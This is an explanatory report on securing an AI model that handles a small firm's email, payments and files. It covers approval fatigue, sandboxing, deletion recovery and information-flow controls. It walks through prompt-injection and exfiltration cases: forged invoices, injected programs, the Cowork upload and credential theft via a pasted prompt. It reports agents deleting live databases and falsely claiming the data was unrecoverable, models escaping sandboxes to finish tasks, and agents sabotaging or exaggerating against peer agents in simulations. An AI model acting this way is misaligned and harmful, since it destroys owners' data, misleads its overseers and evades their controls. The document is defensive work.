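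Fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better answers. Yan had another group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules lowered the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve every action.

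It is unclear why. People who chose "never" didn't see requests they would have refused, which raises the approval rate among the remaining requests but can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Yan also assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random. Still, the result suggests the owner should decide what she can in advance. For example, she could forbid the assistant to change payment limits and let it pay known suppliers below the cap without asking.

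### Calls that never reach the owner

A confirmation step cannot stop a call that the policy allows without confirmation, because nobody sees a request for it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who becomes more likely to approve with each request in a session. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when nothing required confirmation, 35% when everything did, and 31% when only amounts and new payees did. In that last case, most of the successes, equal to 25% of all sessions, came from actions that the policy allowed without confirmation.

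These figures depend on assumptions about fatigue, and the difference between 35% and 31% is too small to settle which policy is better. They do show where a narrow policy leaves the firm exposed. In another test, the agent split a payment into amounts too small to need approval. This always worked under every approval design when the total was uncapped, and never worked when it was capped. The caps, recipient lists and checks on account numbers therefore have to cover every call that the owner won't see.

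### When the agent keeps asking

An attacker can also make the agent send one request after another until the owner approves one by mistake. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this with an approver that sometimes misses details. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded. ASU allows only one pending request per session and stops accepting new ones after three refusals. This gives the attacker fewer chances, but the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The exact rate depends on how often the simulated approver makes mistakes, which the researchers had to assume.

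None of the seven toolkits that could be tested for this limited the number of approval requests within a run. In five of them, one model turn could produce 20 pending approvals. The firm should therefore set its own limit. Since the owner normally gets about three requests a day, the guard could suspend the assistant after two refusals or five requests within an hour. She could then look for the email that caused the requests before answering any more.

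## What does a sandbox contain when an agent runs code or deletes data?

A sandbox limits which files, other processes on the computer, network connections and credentials a program can reach while it runs. These limits matter for `run_code` because a guard cannot check its argument against a rule the way it can check an email's recipient or a payment's amount. The argument is a whole program, and nobody can reliably tell from a program's text everything it will do.

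Suppose the owner asks the assistant to add up the month's invoices, and one invoice contains a prompt injection. The model writes a program that adds up the amounts, but also searches the computer for passwords and uploads them to an attacker's website. In a well-configured sandbox, the call goes like this:

1. The guard allows `run_code`, and the harness starts the program inside the sandbox.
2. The program finds copies of the invoices and an empty folder for its results. It cannot open anything else on the owner's disk, so the search for passwords finds nothing.
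3. The program runs without administrator rights and cannot see or stop the computer's other programs. Any program it starts has the same limits.
4. The program tries to contact the attacker's website. The sandbox has no network connection, so the upload fails.
5. The program looks for keys in its own settings. The harness never put the payment key or mailbox password there, so the program could not log in as the firm even if it had a connection.
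6. The program prints the total. The harness adds this output to the model's text and discards the sandbox.

The program's output is still untrusted. It could include customers' details or a new instruction beside the total, and the model could then put them in an email.

The file and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent can send out any secret file it can read. Without file limits, it can alter the system to give itself network access.

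### Harm through a permitted service

`send_email` and `pay_invoice` normally run outside the sandbox because they need the mailbox password and the payment key. A sandbox around `run_code` therefore has no effect on the €2,400 payment. The owner could put the whole assistant in a sandbox, but she would have to allow connections to the email and payment services, and the forged payment would use the payment connection.

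Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that an outsider reported. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because the product needs to contact Anthropic to work.

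Anthropic concluded that allowing access to an address means allowing everything a program can do there. It added a proxy, which relays network traffic and accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own token.

The firm could lose data in the same way if sandboxed programs are allowed to contact its email service. An injected program could log in with the attacker's key and send the customer list from the attacker's mailbox. The firm's recipient allow-list and email log cover only its own mailbox, so they would not stop or record the message. The owner should block sandboxed programs from contacting the email and payment services and have the assistant use the guarded tools instead.

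Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach matters even when a permitted person makes the request. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the address would have prevented the theft.

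A proxy can let a program use a service without holding its key. Docker (2026) describes running OpenClaw in a small virtual machine whose proxy adds the model provider's keys to outgoing requests. The agent can't leak the keys because it never has them, but it can still use them for any request the proxy accepts. A proxy that holds a payment key would therefore need the same checks as the guard. The proxy in Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code makes such a check for code before it attaches the real GitHub token, confirming that the program is sending changes only to the branch chosen for the session.

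### OpenClaw's settings

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes three separate controls. The sandbox setting determines where tools run, the tool policy determines which tools an agent has, and elevated mode lets commands run outside the sandbox.

The sandbox is off by default. An operator can turn it on for every session or for every session except the main one. Leaving out the main session is risky for the firm, because OpenClaw puts direct messages there by default. The accountant's forwarded invoice would arrive in the one session whose programs run directly on the owner's computer.

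When OpenClaw's sandbox is on for every session, commands and file tools run in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host computer's operating system kernel. The Gateway, OpenClaw's central program, still runs on the host. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the default container has no network access, a read-only system disk and none of the host's environment variables, where people often store keys. The developers call the sandbox an imperfect boundary that still helps "when the model does something dumb."

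The operator also chooses how much of the agent's workspace, its ordinary working folder, the sandbox can reach. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* lists three settings.

| Setting | What a sandboxed program can do with the workspace |
|---|---|
| `none` (the default) | Nothing. It gets a separate folder that it can read and write. |
| `ro` | Read the files. OpenClaw also turns off its file-editing tools. |
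| `rw` | Read, change and delete the files. |

OpenClaw copies incoming attachments into the sandbox, so the `none` setting could be enough for adding up invoices. If the sandbox is on a remote machine, the `ro` setting alone does not stop shell commands from changing files there, so the remote machine has to enforce read-only access itself.

Each agent can have its own list of permitted and forbidden tools. A later rule can remove more tools but cannot restore one that an earlier rule removed. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* gives examples of a family assistant that can only read files and reply in the current conversation, and a rule that removes all of one service's tools whose names start with "delete". Because these rules match tool names, an agent without file-editing tools can still change or delete files through a shell command where the sandbox allows it.

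For sandboxed sessions, the operator must permit add-on tools, such as one that sends Outlook mail, on a second list. The operator can therefore keep email out of sessions that run code. But a sandbox does not by itself block messages. A sample profile in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* puts a public agent in a sandbox with no file or command tools but still lets it use Slack and WhatsApp.

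Elevated mode is for commands that cannot work inside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Elevated mode* says that only listed people may turn it on, for one message or a whole session. Approval rules still apply, but the default setup for a single trusted operator has no approval prompts. Like an inbound permission, the list is a check on the sender. If the accountant turned on elevated mode for a session and later forwarded the forged invoice in that session, a program influenced by the invoice could run on the owner's computer. An operator can prevent this by removing the command tool, which elevated mode cannot restore, or by giving the accountant a role that requires the sandbox.

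### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses operating system features instead of a container. Once the user turns it on, commands can change files only in the project folder, and a proxy prompts the user before a command contacts a new address. By default, though, commands can read almost the whole disk, according to Anthropic's guide to sandboxing in Claude Code. OpenClaw's default container hides far more of the disk. A firm that used Claude Code's sandbox would need to block access to its private folders, since a program could otherwise read a payment key saved outside the project folder.

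Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that the command sandbox does not restrict connectors to outside services, which run on the host. An email connector would therefore send mail just as it would without the sandbox. Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended work and offers ways to isolate the whole program, including its connectors.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. This reduction makes sense for programmers, because most of their agents' commands affect only project files. The figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic did not publish one for harm prevented.

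The firm's requests would fall by much less. In the earlier example of 65 requests a day, `run_code` accounted for six. Removing 84% of those six would leave about 60 requests a day, because the owner would still need to check emails and payments.

### How isolation fails

Configuration errors are a common weakness. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A setting makes this a hard failure instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside. The user normally has to approve, and a tired user might do so without thinking. Another setting disables these retries outside the sandbox.

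Shared folders can also weaken the sandbox. OpenClaw makes an extra shared folder writable unless the operator marks it read-only. Sharing the socket that controls Docker is worse, because a program in the sandbox could use it to take over the host.

Network lists also have gaps. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to hide its real destination. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which adds a network list to OpenClaw and prompts the operator about addresses not on it. NemoClaw's most permissive setting includes Slack and Outlook, which can also carry data out.

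Shared credentials can undo the separation between two agents. In OpenClaw, an agent with no login of its own for a service can use the main agent's. Even if the two have separate containers and folders, the payment service would treat them as one customer with one balance. The owner should give each agent its own limited credential, so that she can cancel one without affecting the other agent.

The isolation software can also have flaws. Anthropic found that its virtual machines and other widely used components held up well, but its custom network proxy failed. It reports that Claude models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder, since a company's security software may be unable to inspect activity inside the virtual machine.

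### Recovering 500 deleted messages

`delete_message` acts on the email service, so a sandbox on the owner's computer doesn't limit it. Summer Yue's agent likewise deleted mail through access she had given it. An assistant that tidies a mailbox has to remove some messages, but the owner can arrange for them to be recoverable.

A message moved to the trash stays in a folder for a while, usually 30 days in Gmail. Similarly, a service with a retention period accepts the deletion but keeps the data for a set time. A snapshot is a copy of the mailbox at one moment. The owner can also give the assistant a credential that lets it move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently.

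Gmail offers such a credential. A program with the `gmail.modify` permission can read and send mail, but it cannot bypass the trash to delete messages permanently, which requires full access to the mailbox. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* advises developers to use the trash instead. Because `gmail.modify` still allows sending, it does not replace the recipient allow-list.

With full access, a program can permanently delete up to 1,000 messages in one request, according to a guide by Qasim Muhammad of Nylas. A guard that allowed 20 deletion calls a day could let an agent delete 20,000 messages. The guard should count messages and hold any call that would delete an unusual number.

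Suppose the assistant deletes 500 messages on a Tuesday afternoon. The firm takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. every night and keeps each one for 90 days in a separate account. Twenty of the deleted messages arrived after that morning's snapshot. Each row of the table shows what the owner could recover with that measure alone.

| Measure | If she notices the next day | If she notices after 40 days |
|---|---|---|
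| Permanent deletion, no copy | 0 | 0 |
| Trash for 30 days, with a full-access credential | 500 if the assistant used the trash, 0 if it bypassed it | 0 |
| Trash for 30 days, with a credential that cannot delete permanently | 500 | 0 |
| 48-hour retention period | 500 | 0 |
| Nightly snapshots | 480 | 480 |

With the restricted credential and nightly snapshots, she could recover all 500 messages the next day and 480 after 40 days. She should copy the missing messages back from the snapshot, because restoring the whole mailbox could overwrite newer mail. The assistant must not be able to log in to the account that holds the snapshots, or it could delete those too.

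Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The agent could presumably still erase a file's contents by overwriting them, so the owner would also want earlier versions of the files.

### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it. The newest full backup Crane had left was three months old, and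 he spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company describes what had gone wrong on its side. The agent had found a Railway access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion request directly. Several of the measures described above were missing or incomplete:

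- **Hidden credentials.** The agent could read a token that its task did not call for.
- **A narrow credential.** The token covered the whole Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment.
- **A retention period.** A deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one sent directly by a program took effect at once.
- **Independent snapshots.** The same request also affected the backups, which then looked unavailable to the customer. Railway kept further copies off-site for disasters.

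A network limit might not have helped, because an agent working on a Railway test environment could need to contact Railway. A token restricted to that environment would have made the request fail. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to the backups.

A similar accident happened on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. The agent was doing development work but could change the live database, and Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. If the firm's assistant reports that messages are permanently deleted, the owner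 should check the trash and the snapshots before she believes it.

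## What can still go wrong when every call passes its check?

A firm's assistant may read the payroll file, because it sends out the payslips. It may also email Ben, who works for the firm's accountant and is on the recipient allow-list. The owner tells the assistant to send Ben what he needs on staff costs. He needs a single total, but the assistant copies the whole payroll file into an email to him. The guard allows both the read and the email because each is permitted, so Ben learns everyone's salary even though nobody attacked the assistant.

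Harm can also build up from one small action repeated many times. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to keep the inbox tidy, by which she means deleting newsletters. The guard holds any request that would take the day's deletions above 20 messages. After a week the assistant runs out of newsletters and starts deleting old customer correspondence, 20 messages every working day, so the guard never holds a request. In 250 working days it deletes 5,000 messages. The trash keeps them for 30 days and the firm's snapshots go back 90 days, so about 3,700 cannot be recovered.

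Both patterns occur in real products. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Such an email can still leak data, because it can contain an image that loads from an outside website when the user opens the message. The image's address can carry stolen data, such as a download link to one of the user's files.

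In another case, from July 2026, the chatbot Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened, so it could not put a secret into an address of its own. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the name. Claude was permitted to open every link, and the sequence of links it opened revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's web tool from following links on pages it fetches.

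### The chain of authority and the flow of information

Surapani and colleagues would combine two checks at each call, one on the chain of authority and one on the flow of information. The payroll email passes the first, since the chain from the owner to the assistant to the email service is sound. It fails the second because the mistake is in the flow of information from the payroll file through the model to Ben. A guard that checks one call at a time checks the file against one rule and Ben's address against another, but never checks whether that file may go to Ben.

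The general problem is called aggregation, in which permitted accesses combine to reveal something nobody authorized. Database designers have long faced a version of it, because a user can combine several harmless statistics to work out one person's record. Their remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, don't transfer well to an agent that combines emails, calendars and files in ordinary language.

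In their September 2026 survey of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues proposed seven requirements for authorizing agents and rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one. The table gives the best rating that any family received.

| Requirement | What it means for the firm's assistant | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The firm can trace a payment to the person who asked for it. | Substantial |
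| Explicit delegation | A record states what that person allowed, and for which task. | Substantial |
| Narrowing | A helper agent never gets more authority than the assistant has. | Complete |
| Limits on aggregation | Permitted calls can't add up to more than the task needs. | Partial |
| Time limits | Authority ends with the task, or when the owner withdraws it. | Substantial |
| Enforcement at the call | Software outside the model can refuse a call. | Complete |
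| Reliable records | The assistant can't alter the log. | Substantial |

A mechanism is called "complete" only within its own area. Sandboxing is called complete for enforcement because it controls a program's access to the computer, but it doesn't control what the firm's emails contain.

Limits on aggregation scored worst by a clear margin. Two families of mechanisms partially met the requirement, and the other eight did not meet it at all. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the total use of information based on the original task. The ratings are two authors' judgments of published work, so the authors could have missed unpublished features in commercial products. A spending cap limits only the total money spent, and it is the same whatever the owner asked for.

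Their checklist for operators includes whether any two permitted tools, used together, would disclose more than the task requires. The firm's owner could check this in an afternoon, because her assistant's five tools make only ten pairs. An assistant with 30 tools has 435 pairs. Even a complete check of pairs would miss the deletions, which involved only one tool.

### When two agents share resources

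Suppose the firm adds a second assistant to handle purchasing, and the two share a daily cap of €5,000. The purchasing assistant could cancel the other's scheduled payments if its login allows that. While making only payments that the guard allows, it could also mark its own bills as urgent and use up the cap before the other assistant can pay its bills.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied both kinds of interference in simulations. Two copies of a model worked side by side, each with a written assignment, but the system let either one act on the other's work. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to interfere. Kanchi counted a crossing whenever an agent changed something that belonged to the other's assignment.

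In the first simulation, each agent had to prepare a software release before a deadline, using a shared pool of machines. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether a list of possible actions included sabotaging the other's release, and whether the agent was told what the sabotage would achieve. Competing agents received the reward

50 + (own score − other agent's score) / 2

An agent heading for a score of 0 against 100 could therefore raise its reward from 0 to 50 by ruining the other's release.

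Three models each ran 52 episodes under every combination. When the agents competed and the list included both the sabotage and its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Without the stated payoff, the counts fell to 20, 3 and 6. No model crossed when the list left the sabotage out, though the tool for it was still available. An operator can apparently reduce the risk a great deal by not suggesting actions outside an agent's job. But the agent that started behind never finished its own release, so the results don't show that agents chose sabotage over an honest approach that would have worked.

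Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed in a combined 100 episodes. Their stated reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose job it was, so they might be less careful when crossing looks harmless. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognized it was being tested.

The second simulation tested whether blocking crossings also prevents harm. Each agent had to resolve a security incident by a deadline and needed a shared slot to do so. The schedule left both agents two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline was avoidable. An agent could delay the other by lowering the severity rating of the other's incident, which was a crossing. It could also exaggerate the severity of its own, which was within its assignment. Kanchi tried two guards, a fixed rule that refused any action on the other agent's incident and a smaller model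 that judged each call. Each figure below is out of 40 episodes.

| Model | Crossings, no guard | Deadlines missed by the other agent, no guard | Missed with the fixed rule | Missed with the judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Both guards stopped every crossing. The fixed rule was certain to, because it refuses exactly what Kanchi counts as a crossing. Missed deadlines also almost disappeared, which is more informative. With the fixed rule, both agents finished on time in every episode, whereas without a guard Sonnet's pairs did so in only 16 of 40. Blocking the crossings therefore prevented most of the harm rather than shifting it to the other agent.

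Exaggeration got past both guards. Kanchi recorded five cases in the guarded episodes, one of which made the other agent miss its deadline. Five is a small number, but each exaggeration would probably have done more damage if the schedule had less slack. The judging model was no better than the fixed rule at accounting for consequences. It judged calls by whose incident they named, and in a separate demonstration it blocked a call that would have helped the other agent.

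To stop an agent from exaggerating severity, a guard must get the true severity from a source the agent can't influence. The firm's guard could take due dates from supplier contracts and ignore the purchasing assistant's "urgent" mark. Giving each assistant its own cap would be simpler.

### Labels that follow the data

To stop the payroll email, the guard has to track what data went into it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data an agent handles. One label lists who may read the data, and the other marks it as trusted or untrusted.

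Anything the agent makes from the data inherits the data's labels. If the owner and the accountant may read the payroll file, and they and Ben may read the order book, then only the owner and the accountant may read a text that draws on both. The whole text is also untrusted if any of the data used in it is.

An operator can then set two rules. A call with serious effects may run only if nothing untrusted influenced it. A message made from the sources *d*₁ to *d*ₙ may go out only if

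recipients ⊆ readers(*d*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*d*ₙ)

which means that every recipient must have permission to read every source. Ben may not read the payroll file, so the guard refuses the email. Rewording the salaries wouldn't help, because the guard checks the labels and doesn't search the text. But the same rule also blocks the total that Ben needs. The owner would have to approve an exception, such as a small program that adds up the salaries and labels only the result as readable by Ben.

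Labels also spread fast, because FIDES labels a model's answer according to everything the model has read, since it is hard to tell which parts influenced the answer. After reading one email from a stranger, the assistant could no longer make any payment.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the main model. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. To get information about the text, it can query a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

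For example, the owner might ask the assistant to check whether Paperco has confirmed Thursday's delivery and, if so, to tell the warehouse. The second model reads Paperco's email and answers "yes". The main model then writes to the warehouse without having read that email. An operator can decide that a single yes or no is safe to act on, since it can't contain an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules turned off, and never with the rules on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the rules on, which they excluded after inspection. Throughout the experiment, they also excluded attacks that only altered some text, as well as messages that their rules allowed. The zero therefore means only that no attack broke the rules, and hostile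 text may still have influenced the agent.

The security came at a high price. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
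| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Hiding data recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the rules. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o using the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better still.

However, a better model can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. In many of the banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is close to what the firm wants done with its invoices.

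Labels also have to be correct. In this test, Costa and colleagues could mark as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, but a firm doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. FIDES also doesn't cover what people can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant emails Ben only when payroll goes over budget, he learns something just by receiving the email. Yes-or-no answers could also add up, much as Paul's links did, so an operator should limit how many the agent can get from one private source. Labels don't count actions either, so they would allow all 5,000 deletions.

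### Keeping three things apart

A simpler approach than tracking every piece of data is to limit which capabilities an agent can combine in a single run. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker who steals data through prompt injection needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions and the outgoing channel delivers the private data. Willison considers the outgoing channel generally the easiest to remove.

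Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond theft, because its third property covers any change to the outside world, including payments and deletions. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent must either start a new session with an empty context or be supervised by a person or through another reliable check. The firm's assistant has all three, so the owner would have to give one up.

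| Property given up | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Pay bills that the owner enters herself, without opening the inbox |
| Private data | Answer strangers' questions from the public price list |
| Free outgoing actions | Read the inbox and prepare emails and payments for the owner to approve |

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first searches the web without access to private systems, then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate.

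The rule is easy to apply too loosely. Meta suggests accepting emails only from trustworthy senders as one way to keep out untrusted content, but the accountant is trustworthy and still forwarded the forged invoice. Meta also suggests restricting outgoing messages to trusted recipients, but Ben is a trusted recipient. Two sessions can also recreate the forbidden combination if one leaves a note that the other reads. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, which caused the payroll email.

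*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action, including through what the agent passes on to other agents.

One of their six patterns suits invoices well. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, and another model then emails the invoices to the accounts department. A hostile file can be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't affect how the models treat the other files. FIDES and CaMeL build on a related pattern that separates the model with tools from the one that reads untrusted text.

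### The firm's assistant in two parts

The reader described earlier passed its summary on to the main agent, and the summary included the forger's account number. A safer design restricts what the reader can pass on. The owner could divide her assistant into a reader without tools and an actor that never sees an email:

1. The harness gives one email to a fresh copy of the reader. The reader has no tools, no memory of other emails and no access to the firm's files.
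2. The reader fills in a form. It picks the type of message and the supplier from fixed lists, enters the amount and due date, and gives an invoice number of at most 20 letters and digits. It also answers yes or no to whether the message mentions new bank details. The form has no space for an account number or free text.
3. Ordinary software checks the form. It rejects values in the wrong format, unknown suppliers and invoices that the firm has already paid.
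4. The actor receives the checked fields and the owner's request, and asks to pay Paperco €2,400 for that invoice.
5. The guard looks up Paperco's account in the firm's records, checks the spending cap and makes the payment.

Step 2 drops the forged account number because the form has no field for it. If the reader flags new bank details, the harness holds the payment so the owner can phone Paperco. An injection could make the reader output "no", but the money would then go to the old account.

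A hostile email can still make the reader enter a false amount. If there is an order, the guard can compare the amount with it. A hostile email can also make the reader label a real bill as advertising. A weekly list of emails marked as advertising would let the owner find missing bills.

The payroll file needs separate protection because the actor could still email it to Ben. The owner could move payslips to a separate run that handles no other email, can write only to employees, and sends each employee only their own payslip. The actor would then have no access to the file, and a small program could give the actor the quarterly total.

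Dividing the assistant doesn't limit how often it repeats an action, so the harness also needs a running total for each standing request. If the harness held all deletions after the first 100 in a month and showed the owner a list of what had been deleted, she would see the first 100 newsletters after a week and could end the task before the assistant started deleting her customers' letters.

### What the firm would lose

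Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that dividing an email assistant would barely limit most uses, since the assistant shouldn't take new instructions from strangers anyway. The FIDES results are less encouraging, even for office work, although they come from a weaker model than the firm would use today. Neither is based on a design like the firm's, and nobody appears to have measured such a design on a small firm's real mail.

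The loss would depend on the kind of message. Bills fit the form well. A supplier who asks when the firm paid an invoice can also get an automatic answer. The reader passes on the type of question and the invoice number, the software confirms that the sender's address belongs to that supplier, and the actor fills in a standard reply with the payment date. But no form fits an email from a customer who complains that half an order arrived damaged and proposes a discount. The owner would have to answer that email herself, or let the reader draft a reply for her to approve.

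Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a reader with private data could hide some of it in a draft as invisible characters. The firm's reader has only the email it is answering, so it has nothing else to leak.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT makes a similar trade. According to Willison's June 2026 post, it limits outgoing network requests, which gives an injection fewer ways to send data out, but the injection can still make an answer wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, acknowledged that the mode removes some functionality and recommended it only for people at higher risk.

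Better models and automated reviewers might make such restrictions less necessary. Willison also reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with an automated reviewer. Even if all the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios and targeted coding agents. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still favors keeping harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. The test also concerned injections, which were not involved in the payroll email or the deletions.

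Before she changes anything, the owner can estimate her loss by running the reader on two weeks of incoming mail, with the actor switched off, and counting the emails that don't fit the form.
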